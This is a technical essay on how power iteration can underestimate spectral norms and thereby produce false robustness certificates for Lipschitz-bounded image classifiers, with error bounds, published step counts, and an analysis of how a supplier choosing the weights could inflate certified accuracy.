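O'Leary and colleagues wrote that a few iterations often give a good approximation, even for a large matrix with a small gap. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and a start vector with equal components, 21 steps are enough to estimate the largest eigenvalue to within 10%, whatever the other eigenvalues are, and three steps are enough if an error of 50% is acceptable. At 10% accuracy, making the matrix ten times larger adds about eight steps. Prach's paper agrees with this mathematics but reaches a different conclusion because he needs 27 norms that are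 jointly accurate to 1%, whereas O'Leary and colleagues wanted a rough size for one eigenvalue.

The equation for ρ gives the largest possible error for any number of steps. The table assumes 27 layers of dimension 65,536, a start vector with equal components along all singular directions, and the worst possible singular values in every layer.

| Steps per layer | Shortfall in each norm | Shortfall in the product of 27 norms | Computed radius divided by correct radius |
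| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18% | 99.5% | 195 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 42% | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.20% | 5.3% | 1.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.020% | 0.54% | 1.005 |

The error in each norm is almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of steps. The error in the certified radius falls faster at first, because many of these errors are multiplied together. With 10 steps, the certificates would be worthless in the worst case. After 10,000 steps, the error is smaller than many people would care about, but the certifier is still unsound.

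### Random start vectors

In practice nobody knows the overlap t, since finding it would require the top singular direction. But if the start vector is random, we can calculate how likely a small overlap is. A random unit vector in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d, and the chance that the overlap falls below a much smaller value is roughly proportional to that value. *Fast and Simple PCA via Convex Optimization* (2015) uses a bound of this kind, in which the squared overlap is at least p²/(9d) with probability at least 1 − p.

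Substituting this into Prach's limit gives a relative error in the eigenvalue of at most

(1 + log(9d/p² − 1))/(2k), with probability at least 1 − p.

At d = 65,536 and k = 1,000, the error is below 1.2% with a probability of 99%. Allowing an error of 2.1% reduces the risk of failure to at most one in a million runs. Because p appears only inside the logarithm, a much smaller risk requires only a modestly larger tolerance or a few more steps. O'Leary and colleagues similarly calculated that, with a random start, τ² is below 64(n − 1) at least 90% of the time, where n is the number of rows, and that covering this range adds about 19 steps when the tolerance is 10%.

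For Prach's 27-layer network, about 33,000 steps per layer would bring the product of the norms within 1% of the correct value, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure across all the layers. Each step applies a layer and its transpose once to a single vector, so the total is roughly the work of running the network on 66,000 images, and it has to be done only once after training. The result is still too low, so a certifier would have to add a safety margin to it.

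The classical analysis of random starts gives an average error instead of a probability. Kuczyński and Woźniakowski proved in 1992 that the average relative error in the top eigenvalue falls at least as fast as a multiple of log(n)/k, however the eigenvalues are spaced. *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) gives a short modern proof of a similar result, in which the average error after k steps is at most

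(1 + log √(2n) + log k)/k.

For n = 65,536 this is 11.5% after 100 steps, 1.4% after 1,000 and 0.16% after 10,000. The proof splits the eigenvalues at a threshold. Those above it are close enough to the largest to cause only a small error, and the contributions of those below it shrink quickly. Choosing the threshold that minimizes the total error gives the formula. Prach's proof uses the same trade-off, and neither proof needs an eigenvalue gap.

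When there is a gap, a second bound from the same work may be better. The average error is also at most

√(2n) · (λ2/λ1)^k,

where λ1 and λ2 are the two largest eigenvalues of WᵀW. This bound falls exponentially, but only after a delay that *Randomized matrix computations* calls the burn-in period. If the two eigenvalues differ by 10%, the delay is about 59 steps at n = 65,536, which agrees with the example above, where the estimate began to rise noticeably only after 40 steps. In a typical run the error eventually shrinks by a factor of (λ2/λ1)² per step, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as the bound on the average. The average falls more slowly because a few runs start with an unusually small overlap and remain far too low.

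Both bounds are valid for any matrix with a gap, but they can differ greatly. *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method* (Urschel, 2020) illustrates this with a matrix that has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side of it, a standard way to approximate a second derivative. Its largest eigenvalues are very close together. For power iteration on a 1,000-row version, the bound that uses the gap stays above 100% for the first 500,000 steps, so it gives no information. The bound without the gap is below 1.2% after 1,000 steps.

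No such result is possible for the vector. Del Corso proved that for any number of steps, there are matrices on which a random start leaves the vector, on average, almost perpendicular to the top direction. As in Prach's example, these matrices have one top eigenvalue and all the others equal and just below it, but the difference is so small that the iteration has almost no effect. The vector's error is worst as δ approaches zero, whereas the value's error after k steps is worst when δ is of the order of log(d)/(2k), which depends on when the program stops.

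The Lanczos algorithm reduces the error much faster. Urschel quotes a bound from Kuczyński and Woźniakowski on its average relative error after m iterations:

0.103 · (log(n(m − 1)⁴))²/(m − 1)².

For n = 65,536, this bound is about 0.9% after 101 iterations, compared with 11.5% for 100 steps of power iteration. After 1,001 iterations it is 0.015%. Another of their bounds implies that the Lanczos estimate has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being more than 1% too low after 100 iterations. But even with Lanczos, the number of iterations needed can grow with the dimension. Urschel cites lower bounds for a wide class of randomized algorithms, which show that some matrices require a number of iterations proportional to log n before the estimate is of any use.

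All these averages and probabilities require a start vector drawn independently of the matrix. A certifier meets this condition if it draws a new random vector after training, but not if it continues from the last vector used in training, because that vector has influenced the weights. Prach therefore advises against reusing it for the final estimate. The reused vector may have a large overlap with the top direction, which would save many steps, but the random-start theorems no longer limit how small the overlap can be.

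## When does an underestimated norm make a certificate false?

A certificate can be true even if the spectral norms behind it are far too low. For it to be false, three things must all happen:

- The estimate for at least one layer is below that layer's spectral norm.
- The resulting bound for the network is below the true Lipschitz constant of the margin.
- The predicted class changes somewhere inside the radius certified for that input.

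Underestimating a norm does not always make the network's bound too low, and even when that bound is too low, many certificates can still be true.

### Two networks with the same estimate

A network with two classes, no ReLU, and the earlier matrix W = diag(2, 1) computes (2x₁, x₂) from an input (x₁, x₂). One step of power iteration from (0.1, 0.995) estimates the norm of W as 1.19 instead of 2.

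Suppose the margin of class A over class B is the first coordinate, 2x₁, so the network switches to B where x₁ falls below zero. The input (0.3, 0) has a margin of 0.6 and is 0.3 away from that boundary. Dividing the margin by the correct norm gives a certified radius of 0.6/2 = 0.3, which equals that distance. Dividing by the estimate gives 0.504. That certificate is false, because a change of length 0.31 can move the input to (−0.01, 0), where the margin is −0.02 and the network predicts B.

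Now let the margin be the second coordinate, x₂, and keep W and the estimate the same. The input (0, 0.3) has a margin of 0.3 and is 0.3 from the boundary. The correct norm gives a certified radius of 0.15, and the estimate gives 0.252. The second radius is larger than the derivation allows, but the certificate is still true. Moving the input by some distance changes x₂ by at most that distance, so the margin's true Lipschitz constant is 1, and any estimate of at least 1 gives true certificates. Power iteration can't produce a false one here from any start vector, because W never shortens a vector, so the estimate is never below 1.

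Even in the first network, many certificates are true. Certifiers usually check one fixed radius for a whole test set. With a radius of 0.2, the faulty check passes every input whose margin 2x₁ is above 0.2 × 1.19 = 0.238, or whose x₁ is above 0.119. The correct check requires x₁ to be above 0.2. Only inputs with x₁ between 0.119 and 0.2 get false certificates, so the number of false certificates depends on how many test inputs lie in that range. Inputs farther from the boundary, including (0.3, 0), get true ones.

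### The general condition

Let Mij be the true Lipschitz constant of the margin of class j over class i, and let L̂ij be the bound the program computes from its estimated norms. Suppose the program certifies x at radius ε, but class i scores at least as high as class j at some x′ within that radius. The margin is above ε · L̂ij at x and zero or less at x′. It falls by more than ε · L̂ij over a distance of at most ε, so Mij must be larger than L̂ij. In the first network above, the margin fell by 0.62 over a distance of 0.31, a slope of 2, which is above the program's bound of 1.19.

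A false certificate is thus possible only if the computed bound is below Mij. The correct product bound Lij is usually above Mij, so the estimated product can be somewhat lower than Lij without making any certificate false. If Lij is 1.5 times Mij, for example, the estimate can be up to a third too low.

### Sources of slack

Part of the slack comes from layers that stretch different directions, and part from the activation functions. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an extreme case with two neurons in a row:

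y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound is a million, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0. Since y is never negative, the second ReLU always receives zero or a negative number and outputs zero.

In real networks, many neurons are inactive near any one input. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) delete the rows and columns of the weight matrices that belong to these neurons. Doing so never raises a spectral norm and often lowers it. The resulting bound holds only near that input, which is all the input's certificate needs.

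Biases affect the slack too, although the product bound ignores them. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(x + b₂).

Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2 whatever the biases are. If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the terms cancel and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. If b₁ = 0 and b₂ = −1, the function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and the true constant is 1. Kuang and colleagues proved that in wider networks of this kind, with ReLU or tanh, changing only the biases can raise the true constant from zero to a value that grows in proportion to the width, while the bound stays the same.

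Some conservatism remains even if the Lipschitz constant is exact, because the margin check assumes that an attacker can produce any change in the scores up to the permitted size. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certify networks that assign a class to every pixel. They call their bound pessimistic because no nearby input produces some of those changes.

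### How much slack certified networks have

Nobody can compute the slack of a large network exactly, but a search can give an upper bound on it. Leino and colleagues took pairs of test images and altered both images in each pair with gradient steps to make the margin change as steeply as possible between them. The steepest slope they found is a lower bound on the true constant, which limits the slack. They repeated the search within the certified radius of individual test images. The MNIST networks in the table are those for radius 1.58. MinMax is an activation function that sorts its inputs in pairs.

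| GloRo network | Product bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Slope as share of bound | Average steepest slope found near a test image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, MinMax | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.8 |
| MNIST, ReLU | 3.2 | 3.0 | 94% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, MinMax | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MinMax | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 0.8 |

If the estimated product for the first MNIST network were more than 17% too low, it would certainly be below the true constant. That network has seven layers with weights. The last one contributes row differences, which can be computed exactly, so only six norms are estimated. Underestimating each by 3.2% would use up the buffer. In the ReLU version, underestimating each by about 1.1% would be enough.

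The Tiny-ImageNet network appears to have much more slack, but Leino and colleagues warn that their search becomes harder as images get larger. Part of the gap may therefore come from a weak search, and the true constant could be well above 5.9. The last column suggests that slopes near test images are often much lower than the global maximum, which would keep many individual certificates true. But these figures are also lower bounds, averaged over 100 test images, so the slopes near a few images may be far higher.

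To show how much a tighter bound could gain, Leino and colleagues calculated that certifying with 11.0 instead of 15.8 on CIFAR-10 would raise the VRA from 58% to 64%. A program that underestimated the product by 30% would report the same 64%. The usual comparison with attacks would not reveal the mistake, because 64% is still below the network's 69.2% accuracy under attack.

More recent measurements show a similar range. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to find steep slopes within a distance of 0.15 of CIFAR-10 images. For LiResNet, a network designed for certification, the product bound was 37 and the steepest slope found was 22. Training on images with a noise level of 0.25 brought these closer together, to 9 and 7.9, so the bound was at most 14% too high. For ResNet-110, an ordinary network trained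 without noise, the slope was 235 and the product bound about 23 billion. Power iteration could underestimate the norms by a large factor there without making a certificate false, but radii computed from a bound of 23 billion are too small to be useful.

Other methods can show the minimum slack in the product bound by computing a tighter upper bound. Kuang and colleagues report a small MNIST network with a product bound of 26.78, for which semidefinite programming, a computationally intensive form of optimisation over matrices, gives 17.88. The true constant is at most 17.88, so norm estimates whose product was 33% too low would still give true certificates. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), local bounds certify an average radius of 0.0122 at 20 test points, about six times the 0.0020 certified by the product bound.

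So the buffer ranges from a few per cent to many orders of magnitude, and we cannot tell its size from a network's accuracy and VRA.

### Why training for tight bounds shrinks the buffer

GloRo's training can lower the product bound by making the network less steep, but this also tends to reduce the margins. It can also lower the bound by closing the gap between it and the true Lipschitz constant, which leaves the function and its margins unchanged. For example, two consecutive linear layers, diag(2, 1) and diag(½, 1), together return the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 × 1 = 2. If both matrices were the identity, the network would compute the same function with a bound of 1.

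Kuang and colleagues proved this for any number of square linear layers that together return the input unchanged. The product bound is smallest when each matrix stretches all directions equally, and it then equals the true constant. They argue that large nonlinear networks can also represent nearly the same function with many different weights, and that penalising the bound therefore makes it tight. They use this argument to explain the tight bounds that Leino and colleagues found.

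In the linear case, the error of power iteration disappears together with the slack, because when a matrix stretches every vector equally, power iteration gives the correct norm from any start vector. But a trained layer may still have a few singular values slightly above the rest. The estimate can then be too low, and there is less slack to offset the error.

Researchers keep finding ways to remove slack. With the reduced matrices described above, Huang and colleagues reached a VRA of 60.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with GloRo's 58.4%. Their method uses power iteration to compute the norms of different reduced matrices for every input. The number of estimates therefore grows with the number of inputs, while each certificate has less slack to offset an underestimated norm.

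Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed so that the score equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary. For an ideal signed distance classifier, the certified radius equals that distance, which leaves no slack. If a program underestimated the classifier's Lipschitz constant by 1%, every radius would extend past the boundary.

### Dividing a layer by its estimated norm

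Many networks avoid the need for a separate bound by using spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Each layer then has a norm of 1, so the product of the norms is also 1 and the certifier needs only the margin. Brau and colleagues call this the first and most intuitive way to keep the norms of convolutional layers at or below 1. Spectral normalisation normally uses power iteration to estimate the norm. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) describes the resulting layers as 1-Lipschitz, but also points out that the estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds.

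If the estimate is too low, the program divides the weights by too small a number and the layer's norm stays above 1. For example, dividing diag(2, 1) by 1.19 gives diag(1.68, 0.84). The margin is the first output coordinate, so the input (0.3, 0) now has a margin of 1.68 × 0.3 = 0.504. The certifier divides this by the assumed Lipschitz constant of 1 and certifies a radius of 0.504, the same false radius as before.

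The mistake is harder to notice in this form because the certificate formula no longer contains an estimated norm. One can still correct it after training by computing an upper bound on the norm of each divided matrix and multiplying these bounds into the Lipschitz bound. In the example, this would restore the factor of 1.68 and reduce the radius to 0.3.

Residual layers, which add a correction to their input, can make the error larger. One example is the layer from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, whose formula divides by the square of the norm. With an estimated norm s, and where the ReLUs are active, the layer multiplies a change along the top singular direction by

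1 − 2(σ1/s)².

With the exact norm, this factor is −1, which preserves the length of the change. If s is 2% too low, the factor is about −1.08, so a 2% error in the norm becomes an 8% error in the layer's Lipschitz constant. Small errors in the norm are always multiplied by about four in this way.

The paper says that certified evaluation requires power iteration to converge and that 100 iterations are enough. But in the worst case for a layer of dimension 65,536, the estimated norm is still 2% too low after 100 iterations. If this happened in all 27 layers of a network, the product of their Lipschitz constants would be about 8 instead of the assumed 1. For 27 ordinary layers whose weight matrices are divided by the same low estimates, the product would be only about 1.7.

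### Relying on the slack

For many networks, the slack in the bound probably makes underestimated norms harmless in practice. The estimates are often close, and the MNIST network has a third of its bound to spare, so its certificates would stay valid even with fairly bad estimates. But a certificate that relies on slack is a guarantee only if someone has shown that there is enough slack to cover the underestimate.

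The certifier cannot show that the slack is large enough to cover the underestimate. It uses the weight matrices and the scores, and the example with two biases proves that networks with identical matrices can have different slack. A search for steep slopes gives only an upper bound on the slack, while a buffer needs a lower bound, which a failed attack does not give either. Murray reached the same conclusion about rounding errors, which a conservative check may happen to absorb but is not guaranteed to absorb unless someone has bounded them.

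The slack can also change when the network's behavior does not. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves a ReLU network's output the same, but can alter the spectral norms of both weight matrices. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best such rescaling of their MNIST network and lowered its product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. The true constant did not change, so the largest total underestimate certain to be harmless fell from 33% to 19%. Anyone who had found the slack adequate for the original network would have to test it again after rescaling.

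Proving that the buffer is large enough requires a guaranteed upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant, such as the 17.88 from semidefinite programming. If the product of the power-iteration estimates is above 17.88, the certificates are true. But the certifier could then skip power iteration and use 17.88 directly, which would certify larger radii.

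## How accurate are the estimates on networks trained in good faith?

Power iteration makes its worst errors on matrices that mathematicians constructed to slow it down. People who train a network for certification aren't trying to slow it down, and the way they run it can make it far more accurate than expected from so few steps.

### One step per update

Training changes the weights many thousands of times, and running power iteration from a random vector after each change would be slow. But a single update changes a matrix only slightly, so the direction that the matrix stretches most usually moves only slightly too. Programs therefore keep the last vector and start from it after the next update. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues took one step per update this way, following Yoshida and Miyato, who did so in 2017. Tsuzuku's group estimated that this takes about as much computation as adding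 one image to each training batch.

Power iteration steps add up over a training run. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, which introduced the residual layer described earlier, also uses one step per update, and its typical training run has about 200,000 updates. For GloRo's main CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues took five steps per update with batches of 512 images, or about 490 steps for each of 800 passes through the 50,000 training images. In the second half of training, they gradually lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, from 0.001 to 0.000001. The last 100 passes contained about 49,000 steps, during which the weights changed very slowly. On fixed weights, that would be several times as many steps as even the worst-case matrices need for a network error of 1%.

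An estimate can therefore be accurate even with one or five steps per update. Its accuracy depends on whether the vector stays close to the top singular vector as the weights change, and on how the program computes the norms for the final certificates.

### Step counts in published work

After training, the weights no longer change, and authors are supposed to run power iteration for much longer before they issue certificates, but few report how long. The table includes *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024), which compares seven designs for Lipschitz networks. The entries for 2018 and 2021 are mostly of historical interest, since the best VRA on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 rose from about 58% for GloRo to 78.1% by 2024.

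| Work | Steps per training update | Steps for the certificates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tsuzuku and colleagues, 2018 | 1 | No number given |
| Leino and colleagues, 2021 | 1, 5 or 10 | Until a tolerance of 0.00001; no number given |
| Meunier and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 100 |
| Prach and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | No number given |
| Tobler and colleagues, 2025 | No number given | None (proven upper bounds instead) |

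Tsuzuku and colleagues were aware that a certificate needs an upper bound. They offered two ways to get one: computing the singular values directly, or adding an allowance to the power-iteration estimate. If R is the latest estimate of the squared norm, and D is its change in the last step multiplied by the number of input coordinates, the allowance is

(D + √(D(4R + D)))/2.

With one random start vector, the theorem guarantees only about a 20% chance that this allowance is large enough. Taking the largest result from 128 random start vectors lowers the risk of failure to less than one in a trillion. The theorem requires random start vectors, so it does not apply to a vector kept from training. The allowance also shrinks slowly. In a layer with 65,536 input coordinates, the squared estimate must change by less than about 1.5 parts in a billion per step before the allowance falls to 1%. Most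 training programs use single-precision numbers, which are too coarse to represent a change that small.

Leino and colleagues tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 power iteration steps per update and preferred the smaller number when results were tied. After each pass through the training data, they ran power iteration to a tolerance of 0.00001, and they computed all their published VRAs from norms that had converged to that tolerance. They do not report how many steps this took, or which quantity had to change by less than the tolerance. If it was the norm estimate, the rule can stop the iteration far too early, as it would at the first step on one of the hard matrices described earlier.

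GloRo's main competitor at the time was a 2020 method by Lee, Lee and Park that refines a network's spectral norms into a local bound for each input. Leino and colleagues compared the two methods' accuracy, running time and memory use, but gave no step counts for the older method.

Meunier and colleagues justify their 100 steps by the geometric rate at which power iteration converges, but that rate depends on the ratio of the matrix's two largest singular values, σ1 and σ2. If σ2 is 5% below σ1, 100 steps shrink the component along the second singular vector, relative to the first, to less than 0.004% of its original size. If σ2 is 0.1% below σ1, they shrink it only to 82%. The estimate may still be good in that case, but the geometric rate doesn't guarantee it.

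Their networks also need very accurate norms. The largest has 135 of these residual layers, and each multiplies a small error in its norm by about four. If every norm were 0.1% too low, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants would be about 1.7 instead of 1. In the method's favour, the published algorithm takes the stored vector as its input, so the final 100 steps would continue from where training left off.

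Prach and colleagues trained and tested this design alongside six others. For the other iterative procedures, they give separate counts for training and for use. One design sums 5 terms of a series during training and 12 afterwards, and a common method for making matrices orthogonal often runs for 3 rounds during training and 15 afterwards. For power iteration, the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* recommends storing the vector and running one step per update, but gives no number of steps for computing the certificates.

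The missing number could matter because the gaps between designs are small. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, the best network with Meunier and colleagues' layers had a VRA of 65.2%, and the best network with a rival design, LOT, had 64.6%. At radius zero, VRA is ordinary accuracy, which was 76.8% for the first network. If VRA falls linearly between the two radii, a Lipschitz bound that is 5% too low adds about 0.6 points to the reported VRA, as much as the gap between the two networks. In a 27-layer network of this type, an error of only 0.05% in each norm would be enough to make the bound 5% too low.

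Prach and colleagues checked their networks after training in two ways. One check uses the spread of a batch of images around its mean, which a layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 cannot increase. The other runs power iteration on each linear layer. When they applied both to an eighth design, called ECO, they found that its published code produced layers that stretched some inputs, and they left it out of the main comparison. Power iteration is well suited to finding such faults because a result clearly above 1 proves that the layer's norm is above 1, but a result of 1 or less doesn't prove that the norm is at most 1.

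LipNeXt (2026) keeps its matrices orthogonal, so it doesn't need to estimate their norms. Tobler and colleagues trained their networks with GloRo's method. They list the batch sizes, learning rates and other training settings, but not the number of power-iteration steps.

### When the stored vector stops following the weights

Tsuzuku and colleagues found that reusing the vector can fail completely in batch normalisation layers. After training, such a layer multiplies each coordinate of its input by a fixed factor and adds a constant. Its matrix is diagonal, and its spectral norm is the largest factor in absolute value. Each step of power iteration multiplies every coordinate of the vector by the square of its factor and then rescales the vector, which shrinks the smaller coordinates towards zero until only one is left. If training later raises a different coordinate's factor above that one's,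 the estimate does not change.

For example, suppose the factors are 2 and 1. The second coordinate shrinks fourfold per step relative to the first, and after about 75 steps it rounds to exactly zero in single precision. If training then raises the second factor to 3, or even 300, the estimate remains 2 because that coordinate is still zero.

Tsuzuku and colleagues solved the problem by adding small perturbations to the vector at every step. In the example, if a perturbation made the second coordinate one thousandth as large as the first, the two would be equal after about nine steps. They do not say how large their perturbations were.

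A batch-normalisation layer on its own does not need power iteration, because a program can pick the largest factor. In their residual networks, Tsuzuku and colleagues treated each convolution and its batch normalisation as one linear operation, whose matrix is generally not diagonal. But the vector can freeze in any layer that processes parts of its input separately. In a grouped convolution, for instance, each set of channels has its own weights. If the vector's entries for one set are all zero, further multiplication cannot restore them.

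In most other layers, rounding errors leave the vector with a small component in every direction, so the estimate recovers, though this may take many steps. Suppose the vector has settled on a direction with singular value 1, and rounding has left a component of 10⁻⁷ along another direction. If training raises the other direction's singular value to 1.1, its component grows by 21% per step relative to the first and takes about 85 steps to match it. For most of that time, the estimate is 9% too low and barely changes. This does little harm during training, but if training ended at that point, a program that tested for convergence could accept the wrong value.

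GloRo's software saves the stored vectors in the same file as the weights, and Leino and colleagues point out that a user can start from them when certifying. This saves steps, but the file also keeps any vector that was frozen or lagging behind the weights when training ended. Drawing a new random vector, as Prach advises, removes this risk but loses the progress made during training. A certifier could run power iteration from both the stored vector and a new random one, and keep the larger result.

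### Estimates and proven bounds on the same networks

The best available measurement of the error comes from Tobler and colleagues, who trained three networks with GloRo's method and counted how many test images GloRo's own code certified directly after training. Then they repeated the certification on the same images using proven upper bounds on the norms, computed by Gram iteration.

| Test set and radius | Certified with GloRo's estimates | Certified with proven bounds | Difference in certified share | Difference in VRA |
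| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.76% | 95.74% | 0.02 points | 0.01 points |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.70% | 83.65% | 0.05 points | 0.03 points |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.42% | 46.12% | 0.30 points | 0.22 points |

Each true norm lies between the power-iteration estimate and the proven bound, so the share of images that the exact norms would certify lies between the two measured shares. Of the 10,000 images in each test set, underestimated norms can have added at most 2 certificates on MNIST, 5 on Fashion MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. These counts include some certificates that were lost only because the proven bounds are slightly too high. The extra certificates may still be correct, because the product bound is loose.

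Tobler and colleagues could not have measured so small an effect with attacks. When they ran several standard attacks on MNIST, the share of images that withstood all of them was 1.72 percentage points above the share certified with proven bounds, which is 86 times the difference between the two certified shares.

The shares also give a rough idea of how far apart the two products of norms were. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell about 22 points, from 57.7% at radius zero to a VRA of about 36% at radius 0.141. If the drop is linear, a 1% change in the Lipschitz bound moves the VRA by about 0.22 points. This matches the measured difference, which suggests that the products were about 1% apart. The same calculation gives a gap of about 0.3% for the other two networks. On the CIFAR-10 network, Gram iteration can make the product at most about 0.5% too high, so power iteration's underestimate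 would account for the other 0.5%. But the linear assumption is too crude to support a figure that small.

All three networks were small, with 8 to 12 hidden layers of at most 512 neurons each. They had no convolutions or biases. Their inputs had at most 3,072 coordinates, whereas the early layers of convolutional networks can have 65,536 or more. The CIFAR-10 network was also about 30 points less accurate than the best networks trained with GloRo's method. Despite its small size, computing its proven bounds took 19 hours on a laptop, which helps explain why larger networks were not included.

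The result is good evidence that GloRo's estimates were accurate on networks like these. It may not hold for a convolutional network with many more layers, where small errors multiply and the certifier may have run only 100 steps.

### Does training favour norms that power iteration misses?

In *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?*, Prach suggests that trained networks may be unusually hard for power iteration. He thinks there is a "high chance" of worst-case matrices because training optimises the networks "against" the estimate.

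In GloRo, the loss falls when the margins grow and when the estimated norms shrink. The margins grow if a matrix stretches some useful direction strongly, but if power iteration has not found that direction, the estimate stays low and the loss does not penalise the stretch. Gradient descent has no access to the true norm, so it will increase such stretches wherever doing so lowers the loss.

The way programs compute the gradient adds to the problem. According to the technical appendix, they usually treat the stored vector v as a constant instead of differentiating through power iteration. The penalty on ‖Wv‖ then changes only what W does to v, so the rest of the loss can increase how much W stretches directions perpendicular to v, until v turns towards one of them.

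But reusing the vector makes it hard for a large excess to go undetected. Suppose one singular value in a layer of dimension 65,536 is 1% above all the others, and the stored vector overlaps with its direction no more than a random vector would. If the weights stay fixed, the vector needs about 280 steps to turn mostly towards that direction, after which training begins to push the value down. An excess of 0.1% takes about 2,800 steps. Both are short compared with a run of 200,000 updates. For an excess to go undetected longer, it has to be very small, the top direction has to keep moving faster than the vector can follow, or the vector has to be frozen. Very small excesses still matter in deep networks, since 0.1% in each of 27 layers makes the product of the estimates 2.7% too low.

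Prach does not test the conjecture, and his simulations used no trained weights.

Tobler and colleagues' comparison is some indirect evidence against a large effect. GloRo trained their three networks to lower the estimated norms, so the incentive Prach describes was present for hundreds of passes through the data, yet at most 0.30% of the test images gained a certificate from it. However, the networks had far fewer dimensions than those Prach is concerned about, and errors in individual layers can go unnoticed in the share of images certified. A direct test would take a large convolutional network trained with power iteration and compare each layer's estimated norm with a proven upper bound on it.

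## How can someone who chooses the weights exploit the estimate?

Suppose a supplier publishes an image classifier and claims that it has a high VRA at some radius. A careful user doesn't rely on the claim, but downloads the weights, runs a trusted certifier and computes the VRA again. Tobler and colleagues asked whether a dishonest supplier could still get a false figure past this check. The supplier can't change the certifier or the user's test images, but the certifier computes the spectral norms from the weights, and the supplier chose those. (Murray later gave such a supplier another route, through rounding errors in the network's own arithmetic.)

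The supplier has a reason to exploit the estimate, because training for certification lowers accuracy. An ordinary network is more accurate but has a VRA of zero. If the certifier underestimates the network's norms badly enough, the user sees both high accuracy and a high VRA.

### Attackers who control only the inputs

Someone who can only submit inputs has much less power. The norms depend on the weights alone, so no input can make them smaller. They can still look for inputs where an existing underestimate produces a false certificate, or for a fault elsewhere in the certifier.

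Tobler and colleagues found a fault of the second kind in GloRo's margin check. ⊥ should be the highest score that any class other than the winner could reach, but the code left out every class whose score equalled the winner's. If all the scores are equal, no rival remains and ⊥ becomes minus infinity. The code then certifies the input at any radius, even though it lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to find an input that makes every score zero. This worked on all three networks that Tobler and colleagues had trained with GloRo's method.

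A supplier who chooses the weights can make the certificates of ordinary, unaltered images false. An attacker who has to construct inputs leaves the certificates for everyone else's images unchanged.

### How GloRo's vector could shrink to zero

Power iteration rescales its vector by dividing it by its length. GloRo's code added 10⁻⁹ to the length first, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless when the length is close to 1. However, the vector is WᵀWv, whose length is at most σ1² times that of v, and σ1² can be far below 10⁻⁹ in a layer with small weights.

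The effect is easiest to follow in a layer with a single weight w. There WᵀW is just w², and for a positive v each step does this:

v → w²v / (w²v + 10⁻⁹).

Correct rescaling would return 1 every time. To find out where the faulty version leads, take the reciprocal of both sides:

1/v → 1 + (10⁻⁹/w²) · (1/v).

If w² is above 10⁻⁹, the factor in brackets is below 1 and v settles at 1 − 10⁻⁹/w². For w = 1, v is one part in a billion below the correct value. For w = 0.0001, v is 0.9. If w² is below 10⁻⁹ (w below about 0.000032), 1/v grows without limit, so v shrinks to zero. In a larger layer, the vector shrinks at least as fast as it would for a single weight equal to σ1.

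Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the fault on a toy network with one input, one hidden neuron of weight 10⁻⁵, and two outputs of weights 1 and −1. The network predicts the first class for positive inputs and the second for negative ones. GloRo's code estimated the hidden layer's norm as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low. An input of 1 has a margin of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and is at distance 1 from the boundary, but the low estimate gives it a certified radius of 1.06. Tobler and colleagues' own formally verified certifier gave a bound just above the true Lipschitz constant of the margin.

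A shrinking vector doesn't by itself explain the 6%. Tobler and colleagues write the final estimate as ‖Wv‖/‖v‖, and there the length of v cancels out. The reported number does fit a calculation in which the code adds 10⁻⁹ a second time, to ‖v‖². Starting from 1, the values of 1/v are 11, 111, 1,111 and 11,111. After these four steps,

w · √(v²/(v² + 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 9.4346 × 10⁻⁶,

which agrees with the reported estimate to five digits. This is a reconstruction from one number, and the paper doesn't give the formula. If it is right, a fifth step would lower the estimate to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ and a sixth to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, so running the iteration for longer would make the result worse.

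### The rescaled MNIST network

For a realistic test, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled all the weights in the last one.

Like the rescaling described earlier, this leaves the network's answers unchanged. Computers store numbers in binary, so halving and doubling are exact unless the numbers become extremely small or large. The true product bound also stays the same, because one norm halves while the row differences in the last layer double.

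GloRo's certifier computes the last layer's row differences directly but uses power iteration to estimate the norm of the second-to-last layer. If that norm starts at 1, halving it 15 times brings it below the threshold of 0.000032. After that, the estimated norm can fall much faster than the row differences grow, and the computed bound collapses.

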